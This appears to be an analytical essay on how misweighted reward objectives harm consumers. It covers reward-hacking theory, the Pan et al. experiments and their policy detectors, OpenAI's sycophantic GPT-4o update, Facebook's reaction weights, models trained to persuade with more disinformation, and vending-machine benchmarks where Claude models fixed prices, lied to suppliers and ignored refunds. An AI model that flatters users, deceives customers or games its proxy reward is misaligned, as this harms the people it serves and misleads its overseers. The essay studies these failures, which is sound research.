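DR-Gym divides total consumer cost by the number of buildings, so saving 50 households $1 each changes the consumer-cost term as much as saving ten of them $5 each and the other forty nothing. The rule applies to the weight on this average, so it treats the two outcomes the same.

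The simulator's household types show how uneven the savings could be. Suppose each household uses 2 kWh in an hour and only those that accept receive the $0.05 credit. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give price-sensitive households a base acceptance rate of 80% and reluctant ones 40%, before any fatigue. At these rates, a price-sensitive household saves 11 cents on average and a reluctant one less than 5 cents. The reluctant group might include people who can't safely cut back, such as those who depend on medical equipment. The price-sensitive households save more but also give up more electricity, and some may accept because they are short of money.

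### Keeping the operator in business

The rule sets a minimum for the consumer weight but no maximum, so the utility's protection comes from the budget rather than the weights. On a day with a constant wholesale price of $0.08, DR-Gym's utility earns 7 cents on each of about 2,400 kWh, or $168. If it pays out the average budget of $100, it keeps roughly $68. Without a budget, any consumer weight above the revenue weight would favour the full credit in every hour, and the utility would lose 3 cents on each kilowatt-hour.

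Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report that the trained policy kept the utility's revenue positive "in all scenarios". They presumably mean averages over many days, because seven hours at a wholesale price of $1 would cost the utility about $595, far more than it earns in the rest of the day.

For decades, economists have combined a weighted sum with a limit on losses. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) examines how a regulator should set prices and subsidies for a company that knows its own costs better than the regulator does. The regulator maximises a weighted sum of consumer surplus and profit, subject to the constraints that the company must not make a loss and must have no incentive to misreport its costs.

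*Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) describes a regulator who weighs consumer surplus "no less heavily than producer surplus", which is the same rule as the one recommended for DR-Gym. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005), a survey, explains that a regulator may favour consumers because shareholders may have higher incomes than consumers or may live outside the area that the regulator serves.

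Misreported costs are a problem even when the weights follow the rule. In the pricing example, equal weights make the price equal the cost. If the company's true cost is $20 but it enters $30, the system sets the price at $30, customers buy 70 units, and the company makes a $700 profit.

Armstrong and Sappington explain the solution with two possible costs, one low and one high. For each cost the company might report, the regulator sets a price and a payment between consumers and the company. To make honesty worthwhile, a low-cost company must earn at least as much by telling the truth as it could by claiming to have high costs. The regulator can reduce this profit by raising the price for high-cost companies, because they then sell fewer units and the false claim becomes less valuable. The best price for a high-cost company is

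high cost + (1 − α) × (high cost − low cost) × φ / (1 − φ)

Here α is the weight on profit relative to consumer surplus, between 0 and 1, and φ is the probability that the company has low costs. With the same demand as before, costs of $20 or $30 that are equally likely, and no fixed costs, the formula gives these results:

| Weight on profit (α) | Price if cost is high | Profit if cost is low | Profit if cost is high |
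|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $700 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $35 | $650 | $0 |
| 0 | $40 | $600 | $0 |

The constraint prevents the company from making a loss, even if profit has no weight. Without it, a consumer weight only 1.2 times the profit weight was enough to make the product free in the earlier pricing example. Here, when the company's cost is high, a higher consumer weight makes consumers pay more. The regulator accepts the higher price because it reduces the profit that consumers must leave to a low-cost company.

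Armstrong and Sappington show that when a regulator knows a company's costs but can neither subsidise nor tax it, and the company sells one product under increasing returns to scale, the best price equals the company's average cost. The relative weights on consumers and profit then play no meaningful role.

When subsidies and taxes are impossible and costs are unknown, Amador and Bagwell find that a price cap is often the best policy. If the regulator set the cap without considering whether the company would operate, it would be too low for high-cost companies, which would shut down. The regulator may accept that risk for an inessential product, but the cap on an essential service with poor substitutes has to be high enough for even the highest-cost company to break even, which leaves lower-cost companies with a profit. Wei and Zou allow taxes but not subsidies. Under certain conditions,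 their best policy taxes only prices above a benchmark, at rates that rise with the price. The policy has to balance affordability against access, because a tax discourages high prices but makes the product more expensive for customers of companies that charge them anyway.

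## How much damage does a wrong weight do?

Suppose an operator chooses the wrong weights and training finds the best policy for those weights. That policy's shortfall under the true weights depends on how wrong the chosen weights are and how much policies can differ.

### A bound on the loss

Let A be the best policy under the true weights and B the best policy under the training weights. For each objective, let d be A's total minus B's total. Multiplying each d by its true weight and adding the results gives the true loss from using B. Since each true weight equals the training weight plus an error, the loss splits into two sums:

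True loss = sum of (training weight × d) + sum of (weight error × d)

The sum with the training weights is zero or negative, because B scores at least as high as A under those weights. The sum with the errors cannot exceed the total error, ignoring signs, times the largest difference on any objective. Therefore:

True loss ≤ total weight error × largest difference between the two policies

Both sets of weights must be on the same scale, for example by adding up to 1, because only their ratio affects the policy.

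| Policy | Profit | Consumer benefit | Score with training weights (0.6, 0.4) | Score with true weights (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 14 | 7 | 11.2 | 9.8 |

In this example, the training weights favour B and the true weights favour A. Each weight is off by 0.2, so the total error is 0.4. The policies differ by at most 4 on either objective, so the loss can be at most 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Correcting the weights moves the comparison towards A by 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, but B led by 1.2 under the training weights, so the actual loss is 0.2.

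The loss comes closest to the bound when the wrong policy scores only slightly higher than the right one under the training weights. Suppose the earlier company, which can pay a rebate of up to $100, has true weights of 0.4 on profit and 0.6 on consumers. With training weights of 0.501 and 0.499, it pays no rebate. The true loss is 20, and the bound is 20.2.

The differences in the bound are totals over time, so small hourly effects matter. At a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, one cent an hour adds up to a dollar. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, attribute many failures to people misjudging the way small rewards or several objectives accumulate. In one of their examples, a program playing a racing game circles through checkpoints forever to collect points instead of finishing the race.

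If training stops short of the best policy, the remaining gap in the training score adds to the bound. Imperfect optimisation also means the true weights are not always the best ones to train with. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a reward with linear weights helps to select among sampled answers. In the paper, weights shifted slightly away from the true ones gave a lower error than the true weights.

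### A small loss can hide a large transfer

The bound limits the loss in the weighted sum, but consumers can lose much more than that. In the example above, the true score falls by 2% while consumer benefit falls by 30%.

The earlier pricing example shows the same effect in dollars. Suppose a dollar to customers should count as much as a dollar to the company, so the best price is $20. The next table shows what happens if the company trains with too low a ratio of consumer weight to profit weight.

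| Ratio in training | Price | Loss in the sum of both | Customers lose | Company gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $20.79 | $0.31 | $63.05 | $62.74 |
| 0.9 | $27.27 | $26 | $555 | $529 |
| 0.5 | $46.67 | $356 | $1,778 | $1,422 |
| 0 | $60.00 | $800 | $2,400 | $1,600 |

Increasing the error in the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the total loss about 84 times larger but the customers' loss only about nine times larger. Small errors therefore look almost harmless if you measure only the total loss, although they already move money from customers to the company.

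At a switching point, the transfer can be abrupt. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make the best policy jump from one action to another. The proof takes two actions that are equally good under the original reward and makes one slightly better. The jump therefore causes no loss under the original reward, but the people affected may not be indifferent between the two actions.

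In DR-Gym, the credit budget limits the damage a wrong weight can do. Swapping the weights of 0.3 and 0.5 creates a total error of 0.4, and credits can move about $2 per household per day, so the loss is at most about 0.80 a day before the overall scaling factor. If credits had no effect on consumption, the loss would be 0.40, with each household $2 worse off and the utility $2 better off. A program that could raise the average bill by $1,000 might do 500 times as much damage with the same weight error.

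Unlike other faults, misweighting leaves the best policy on the Pareto front, provided every objective has a positive weight. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends this to objectives estimated with some error. If the estimated reward still amounts to a sum of the true objectives with positive weights, the learned policy stays on the true front. This doesn't protect the households, because a policy that never pays credits in ordinary hours can also be on the front.

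An omitted objective has a training weight of zero. The bound still applies, but the resulting policy is no longer guaranteed to be on the front, and the differences between policies can be much larger.

### Almost any wrong weight can rank two policies wrongly

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study when a proxy reward is safe to optimise. Reward hacking means that optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor results under the true reward. The paper calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order.

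Their main theorem is that any two rewards are hackable if neither is trivial, they are not equivalent, and the set of policies includes some policy together with all sufficiently small adjustments to its action probabilities. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same score, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies alike.

The argument is simplest for policies that can pick between other policies at random at the start and then stick with the choice. If two rewards never disagree, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Under each reward, any third policy scores the same as some mixture of these two. Suppose it matches a mixture with a 70% chance of the best policy under one reward, but a 50% chance under the other. A mixture with a 60% chance would then be worse than the third policy under the first reward and better under the second, which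 contradicts the assumption. The percentages must therefore match for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies alike.

For weighted sums, the theorem has a simple interpretation. With weights of 0.6 on profit and 0.4 on consumers, one unit of profit counts as much as 1.5 units of consumer benefit. With the true weights, it counts as much as only 0.67 units. Any change that reduces consumer benefit by between 0.67 and 1.5 units for each unit of profit gained therefore raises the training score and lowers the true one. Moving from A to B is in this range, at 0.75 units. A smaller weight error narrows this range but doesn't eliminate it.

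Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. Their proofs cover finite numbers of states and actions, so they do not strictly apply to DR-Gym, where credits and prices vary continuously.

A wrong weight can do less damage when the set of policies is finite. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each never reverses the order of two cleaning plans. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although the true values are 2.5 and 3.

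This does not mean that the robot will do worse, because with enough time it cleans all three rooms under either reward. But if its battery lasts only long enough to clean either the kitchen or the other two rooms, it chooses the other two and loses 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues' second theorem concerned such finite sets of policies. It originally stated that if at least two policies differ in their visit counts (how often they take each action in each state), then any true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. The simplest counterexample to the original version has two policies. If the true reward prefers one of them, a non-trivial proxy prefers either the same one, which makes it equivalent, or the other,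 which makes it hackable. The paper calls the omission minor, and the main theorem is unaffected.

Neither theorem measures how much damage a disagreement does. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking" and suggest counting only disagreements above some threshold. The May 2026 paper develops this idea for errors in a model of how the world responds, such as a simulator's assumptions about households.

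The same reasoning applies to weights. Two rewards can rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, each by more than a given threshold, only if the total weight error times the largest difference exceeds twice that threshold. In the example with policies A and B, this product is 1.6, so the two rewards cannot rank A and B in opposite orders by more than 0.8 each.

Errors in the simulator can add to errors in the weights. Suppose hourly rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so totals can reach 100. According to the theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the simulator's probabilities could reverse a ranking by up to about 9 points.

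### Nine faulty rewards in four simulations

In the classic 2022 experiment, Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulations and trained policies on each, varying the policies' parameter counts by two to four orders of magnitude.

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Type | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | Wrong weight | No | No |
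| Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Wrong weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Other | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near a merge | Other | Yes | Yes |
| Covid response | Too small a penalty on health costs | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Covid response | Political cost ignored | Other | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | Wrong weight | No | No |
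| Atari game | Penalty for shooting | Other | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Other | Yes | No |

One of the four wrong weights lowered the true reward, compared with four of the five other faults. This fits the idea that misweighting is milder, but nine hand-built cases are weak evidence of how often either happens in practice. Pan and colleagues also varied the strength of optimisation, not the size of the weight errors, so the results do not show how harm grows as a weight gets worse.

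The count is uncertain. The table lists the Atari misweighting as harmless, but in a separate test its true reward rose at first and then fell with longer training. The table presumably reflects only the tests with larger models. In a dataset for testing detectors, Pan and colleagues also labelled 7 of 10 policies from a misweighted merging task and 9 of 12 from a misweighted bottleneck task as problematic. Yet the table lists only one traffic misweighting as harmful. The labels compare each policy with others, so "problematic" need not mean a large loss.

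The sudden shifts are harder to dismiss. With the speed-based proxy, small models let cars merge onto a highway and slightly slowed the traffic there. Above a certain size, the models stopped the merging cars. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the highway, but average commuting time rose too, since the stopped cars never got through. The results for smaller models showed no sign of this change.

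Factors other than size also affected the true reward. Giving a traffic controller finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the Covid simulation, more testing gave the policy better information, but the true reward fell slightly.

The glucose result depends on whose reward is treated as the true one. The proxy measures health risk, while the true reward reflects the interests of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. Larger models lowered the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put the cost of an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. They estimated that the larger model's treatment was more expensive overall. A patient who can afford the insulin might still prefer that treatment.

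### Why a high correlation is not enough

In most of these simulations, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even when optimising the proxy did harm. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy and found that it was generally lower at the end of training than near the beginning.

The damage from a wrong weight can depend on how strongly profit and consumer benefit conflict. Suppose the two are independent and have equal variance. Scores with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then have a correlation of 0.92 with scores that use the reverse weights. If profit and consumer benefit have a correlation of −0.9, the correlation between the scores drops to 0.14, and if every gain for one is an equal loss for the other, it is −1. Early in training, a utility's policy may increase both profit and consumer benefit by eliminating waste, so the wrong weights appear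 to work well. Once the waste is gone, only trade-offs remain, and the wrong weights can rank these differently from the right ones.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that captures the effect of moving away from familiar behaviour. They start from a reference policy on which the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r, and measure both rewards in standard deviations:

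True gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(distance − proxy gain²)

"Distance" is the chi-squared divergence, which grows as the new policy visits situations and takes actions in different proportions from the reference policy. With a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.46 at a distance of 2. At a distance of 10, the lower bound falls to −0.41, so the policy may be worse than the reference despite the same proxy gain. The bound does not cover actions that the reference policy never takes.

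*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that, in general, distance limits the possible error, while the actual error depends on which behaviours a system can reach and how well it searches. A negative guarantee therefore does not mean that harm will occur.

### Does stronger optimisation still make things worse?

Many later experiments use language models, whose rewards often come from another model or an automatic check. Most of the proxy rewards in these experiments are inaccurate measures rather than wrongly weighted ones, so the experiments test the effects of stronger optimisation more directly than those of wrong weights.

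*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern. With ordinary training, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward improved at first, then collapsed with longer training.

Other results are more mixed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) increased optimisation without further training the language model, by sampling more answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. In some cases the true reward fell from the start, and in others it fell only after many samples. Sometimes it stayed flat or declined at first, then suddenly rose at high sample counts. More optimisation is therefore not always worse, and a test at one level of optimisation may not predict the result at another.

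Models also differ in whether they find the fault. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), most unmodified models still benefited from training on an imperfect proxy. When the researchers first trained models on examples of cheating, Llama 3.1 8B was the only tested model with 7 to 8 billion parameters that did not learn to exploit the proxy.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that the general pattern arises because information is lost when a reward reduces many human aims to one score. On this account, different behaviours receive the same score, and stronger optimisation finds the ones that are easiest to produce. A wrong weight fits this explanation only partly, since the reward still measures every objective.

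### Experiments that change the weights

The most systematic test of weights among the recent experiments comes from drug design. *Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (2026) combines three standardised scores, one of which estimates how well a molecule binds to a target protein. The researchers varied the weight on binding for five proteins, with ten runs each, and measured the share of successful molecules.

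| Weight on binding | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | Worse than equal weights for all five proteins |
| 0.33 (equal weights) | Baseline |
| 0.5 | Better than equal weights for four of five |
| 0.75 | Worse than 0.5 for all five, and no clear gain over equal weights for four of five |

Here a moderate change in the weight helped and a larger one undid most of the benefit. This resembles the pricing example, where small errors near the best ratio did little total damage. But the success measure does not divide gains between two parties, so the experiment cannot show a transfer like the one from customers to the company.

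In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained language models to produce diagrams of business processes and gave one aspect of quality three times the weight of each of the other two. The change failed to steer a Llama model and partly worked for a Qwen model, but with side effects on other aspects. The researchers suspect that the heavily weighted score varied too little between candidate answers to provide a useful training signal. If so, a weight can do damage even when it accurately reflects what people want.

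*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) uses a weighted sum as a comparison method for steering a robot without changing its underlying policy. The experiment varied both the weight and the step size, which sets the strength of optimisation, and no single weight was best throughout. A weight of 1 worked best at a step size of 8, but its result fell to 55.6% at a step size of 32. A weight of 0.1 held up at the largest step size but did worse at the smallest.

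The same experiment shows that a policy can do well on a standard score even when the weight is bad. At very high weights, the robot's success rate recovered to the level of the unsteered policy, but only because the robot had stopped following the user's preference about which route to take. A utility could make a similar mistake by checking that its service runs smoothly without checking who receives the credits.

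In these results, the damage from a wrong weight depends on the combination of the weight, the training method and the strength of that training. They don't support the broader claim that more optimisation makes a wrong weight worse. A consumer weight that worked in a short training run needs to be checked again after a longer one.

### Detecting a harmful policy

Often nobody can observe the true reward while a system is running. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether a detector could identify harmful policies by comparing them with a trusted policy, one that people had checked and found acceptable. The trusted policies were small or medium-sized networks. At regular intervals, the detector compared the probabilities that the two policies assigned to each action in the same situation. It then took either the average or the range of these differences over the whole run.

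The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Average difference (Jensen–Shannon) | Average difference (Hellinger) | Range of differences (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
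| Merging, limited monitoring | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commuting time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Covid, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The detectors did fairly well on the two wrong weights, but the samples were tiny. The merging task had seven problematic and three acceptable policies, giving 21 pairs, so reordering one pair changes the score by almost five percentage points. Each detector also scored below 60% on at least one task, and an operator would not know in advance which fault to expect.

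A detector of this kind measures how unusual a policy is, not whether it does harm. If a utility used its existing credit programme as the trusted policy, a new policy that paid credits at better times could look as suspicious as one that stopped paying them. If the trusted policy already neglected some households, continued neglect would look normal.

*SimHack* (October 2026) is a method for predicting reward hacking before training begins. It models how hacking develops in reference runs, then simulates different training settings. Its predictions captured changes in when hacking began across model sizes, learning rates and numbers of sampled answers, and ranked the settings correctly. The researchers recommend it for comparing risks between settings, not as an exact substitute for a full training run.

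## Where have operator-weighted objectives harmed people in practice?

Companies seldom publish the weights they use, so outsiders mostly learn about them when a company explains a mistake, an employee leaks documents or researchers run their own tests. In the cases below, harm arose because a company shifted the relative weights by accident, gave too much weight to a metric that served its own business, or put its own gain first on purpose.

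Only one of these cases, a 2025 update to ChatGPT, involved reinforcement learning in a product people were using. Facebook's news feed is a ranking system that scores posts and shows the highest first. The experiments on sales pitches and campaign messages use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate selected examples. In the simulated businesses, the objective is an instruction to a model that has already been trained.

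### A new reward signal at OpenAI

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept the flattery in check.

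This can happen without anyone lowering a weight. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' clicks score them 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the candid answer. If clicks are added at more than a quarter of the main signal's weight, the flattering answer scores higher. OpenAI's post doesn't give the weights, so outsiders can't tell how large the shift was.

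The new signal came from users, so it nominally belonged to the consumers' side of the reward. But a click records what someone liked at that moment. In its first statement, which a user reposted on the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted to focusing "too much on short-term feedback". The case therefore involves both a wrong weight and a bad measure of users' satisfaction, and giving that measure more weight made the product worse for them.

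For a few days, OpenAI gained better approval scores in its tests. The burden fell on people who took the model's encouragement seriously. OpenAI mentions risks to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but it does not report how many people were harmed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, although not all of them will have used the new version while it was available.

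OpenAI's standard checks missed the model's sycophancy. The new version did well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test with a small group of users. OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the same kind of data the company had just added to the reward, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups was likely to pass. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

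By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided from early use that the model needed correcting. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics are good.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The post describes no experiment that removed only the click signal, so it is unknown how much of the change came from the weights.

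### Facebook's extra points for emoji reactions

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Facebook ranks posts by "Meaningful Social Interactions", a weighted average of likes, emoji reactions, reshares and comments. The system predicts how likely a user is to respond to each post in these ways and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Engagement is a proxy for the company's business goals, because engaged users tend to come back and see more advertisements.

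In 2017, Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, such as "love", "sad" or "angry", as five likes. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that people had been talking to each other less on the site, and Facebook saw a reaction as a sign that a post had made a stronger impression. One employee asked whether the change would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

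The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked. At any weight from one to five, that reaction raised the disliked post's score and made Facebook more likely to show similar material.

Publishers of provocative posts gained a larger audience. Users saw more misinformation and violent content, and Facebook's moderators had to work against the formula. One of their tools halved a harmful post's score. This worked for most posts, but a few had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of a feed.

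The public learned of this in October 2021 from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Facebook had changed the formula by then. The Hill reports that a proposal to reduce the weight of reactions failed at the last moment in 2019 and that the company later cut the weight to one and a half likes. Facebook eventually set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists then found less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence in people's feeds. Nieman Lab reports that users were as active as before.

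If activity really stayed the same, the old ranking was not on the Pareto front on these measures, since users could do better without the company doing worse. This makes the case a better example of a company misjudging which signals served it than of a conflict between operator and consumers. The finding comes from Facebook's own staff, and the press accounts do not give the size of the effects.

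Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the coverage exaggerated the role of anger. The formula favoured both "love" and "angry" reactions over likes, but people clicked "love" about 25 times as often (11 billion times a week, against 429 million for "angry"). This is a fair objection to the claim that Facebook's formula mainly rewarded anger. It does not show that the angry reaction was harmless, because a rare signal can still determine which of two posts ranks higher. The improvement after Facebook removed the angry reaction's weight is more direct evidence of harm.

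Clicks caused similar trouble at YouTube, which ranked videos by how often people clicked on them before 2012. Misleading and sexualised preview images became ubiquitous, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. YouTube then switched to expected watch time, so a video that people abandoned after a minute counted for only one minute. The essay also explains why some websites show advertisements with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus. So few people click on any advertisement that a disgusting one can succeed if one person in a thousand clicks out of curiosity. The system does not measure the discomfort of the other 999, so it gives their reaction zero weight.

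### Models trained to win customers and voters

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train language models purely to win over an audience. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign messages for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Another language model then played 20 people with different personalities, who chose the message they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the winning messages and, in a variant called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

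The prompts told the models to stay truthful, but the simulated customers who chose the winners saw only the two pitches, so an invented feature could help a pitch as much as a real one. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Accuracy was an omitted objective, so the experiment shows the effect of leaving it out rather than of weighting it too low.

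The next table gives the results for text feedback. The third column shows how often the simulated audience preferred the model's message after training to its message before training, so 50% means no improvement. The last two columns show the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Flagged before | Flagged after |
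|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception increased in five of the six rows. In the sixth, Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric in the campaign messages and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts increased in both models.

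The paper's abstract makes the pattern look tidier than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and training method.

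Large relative increases can also reflect small numbers of messages. The test set contained 1,024 products, so if each model wrote one pitch per product, Llama's misrepresentations rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from about 17 posts to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The election results fall between these two cases in how easily chance could explain them, but disinformation rose by roughly a quarter in both models, which makes a coincidence less likely.

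During training, only simulated customers and voters received these messages. El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the ability to persuade carried over to real people. The study did not test whether the descriptions misled anyone into a bad purchase.

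### Businesses with one number to maximise

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, measures how well language models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices, bargains with suppliers and handles refund requests. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the score as the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. The test instructs the model to maximize this balance but does not train it on the score.

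The score gives customers no weight. Like the earlier rebate, a refund reduces the balance by its full amount, unless refusing it would lose the business future sales. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 acted accordingly. Inc. reports that it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then reconsidered. Andon Labs also caught it fixing prices with competitors and lying to suppliers. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude finished with $8,017, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 with $5,478 and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 with $3,591.

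Later models behaved differently under the same kind of objective. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, which still took part in price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 went back to some of the old tactics, such as telling a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that did not exist. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

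These tests use simulated customers, and only simulated money is at stake. The results still show that a profit-only instruction does not determine how a model treats people. Opus 4.8 had the same aim as the others and apparently did not lie to reach it, so a model's earlier training must matter too. Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 5, which earned the most, but this does not show that honesty reduces earnings, because the models differ in many other ways and nobody has compared two versions of one model that differ only in honesty.

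Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the opposite problem in a real shop. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It nevertheless handed out discounts indiscriminately and gave away too many products, which mostly benefited customers at the owner's expense. TechRadar adds that the model also promised refunds it never processed, but given how much it gave away, this looks more like incompetence than an attempt to increase profits.

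### Putting the operator first on purpose

Anthropic then deliberately moved the shop towards profit by adding a second AI agent as chief executive, with a revenue target of $15,000 and a minimum margin of 50% on every item. Anthropic reports that the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Customers paid more, but few people would call this harm, because the earlier prices were a mistake that no shop could afford for long. Whether a deliberate shift towards the operator wrongs anyone depends on the earlier weights.

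Facebook's documents come closer to showing a choice against users. According to one internal report, political parties worried about how the site's 2018 ranking change would affect democracy, including some parties that had become more negative in response to it. Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes because he feared that people would engage less with Facebook, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted on Slashdot. If this account is right, the company knew about a harm to others and kept the weights partly to protect its own metric, which is different from choosing the weights in order to exploit people. Executives acted on some of their employees' concerns, as The Hill notes, and the company eventually removed the weight on anger.

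Putting the operator first is routine in pricing. A company that sets prices only to maximise profit knowingly gives its customers a weight of zero. Not all customers lose from this, and the result can depend on how much the company knows about them. Suppose the company from the earlier pricing example, which has a cost of $20 per unit, has 100 potential customers. Each wants one unit, and the most they would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100. The company always charges whatever earns it the most, but it may be able to sort customers into two groups before setting prices.

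| What the company knows about each customer | Prices | Units sold | Consumer surplus | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 | 40 | $800 | $1,600 |
| Whether they would pay at least $60 | $60 and $40 | 60 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Whether they would pay at least $80 | $80 and $50 | 50 | $650 | $2,100 |

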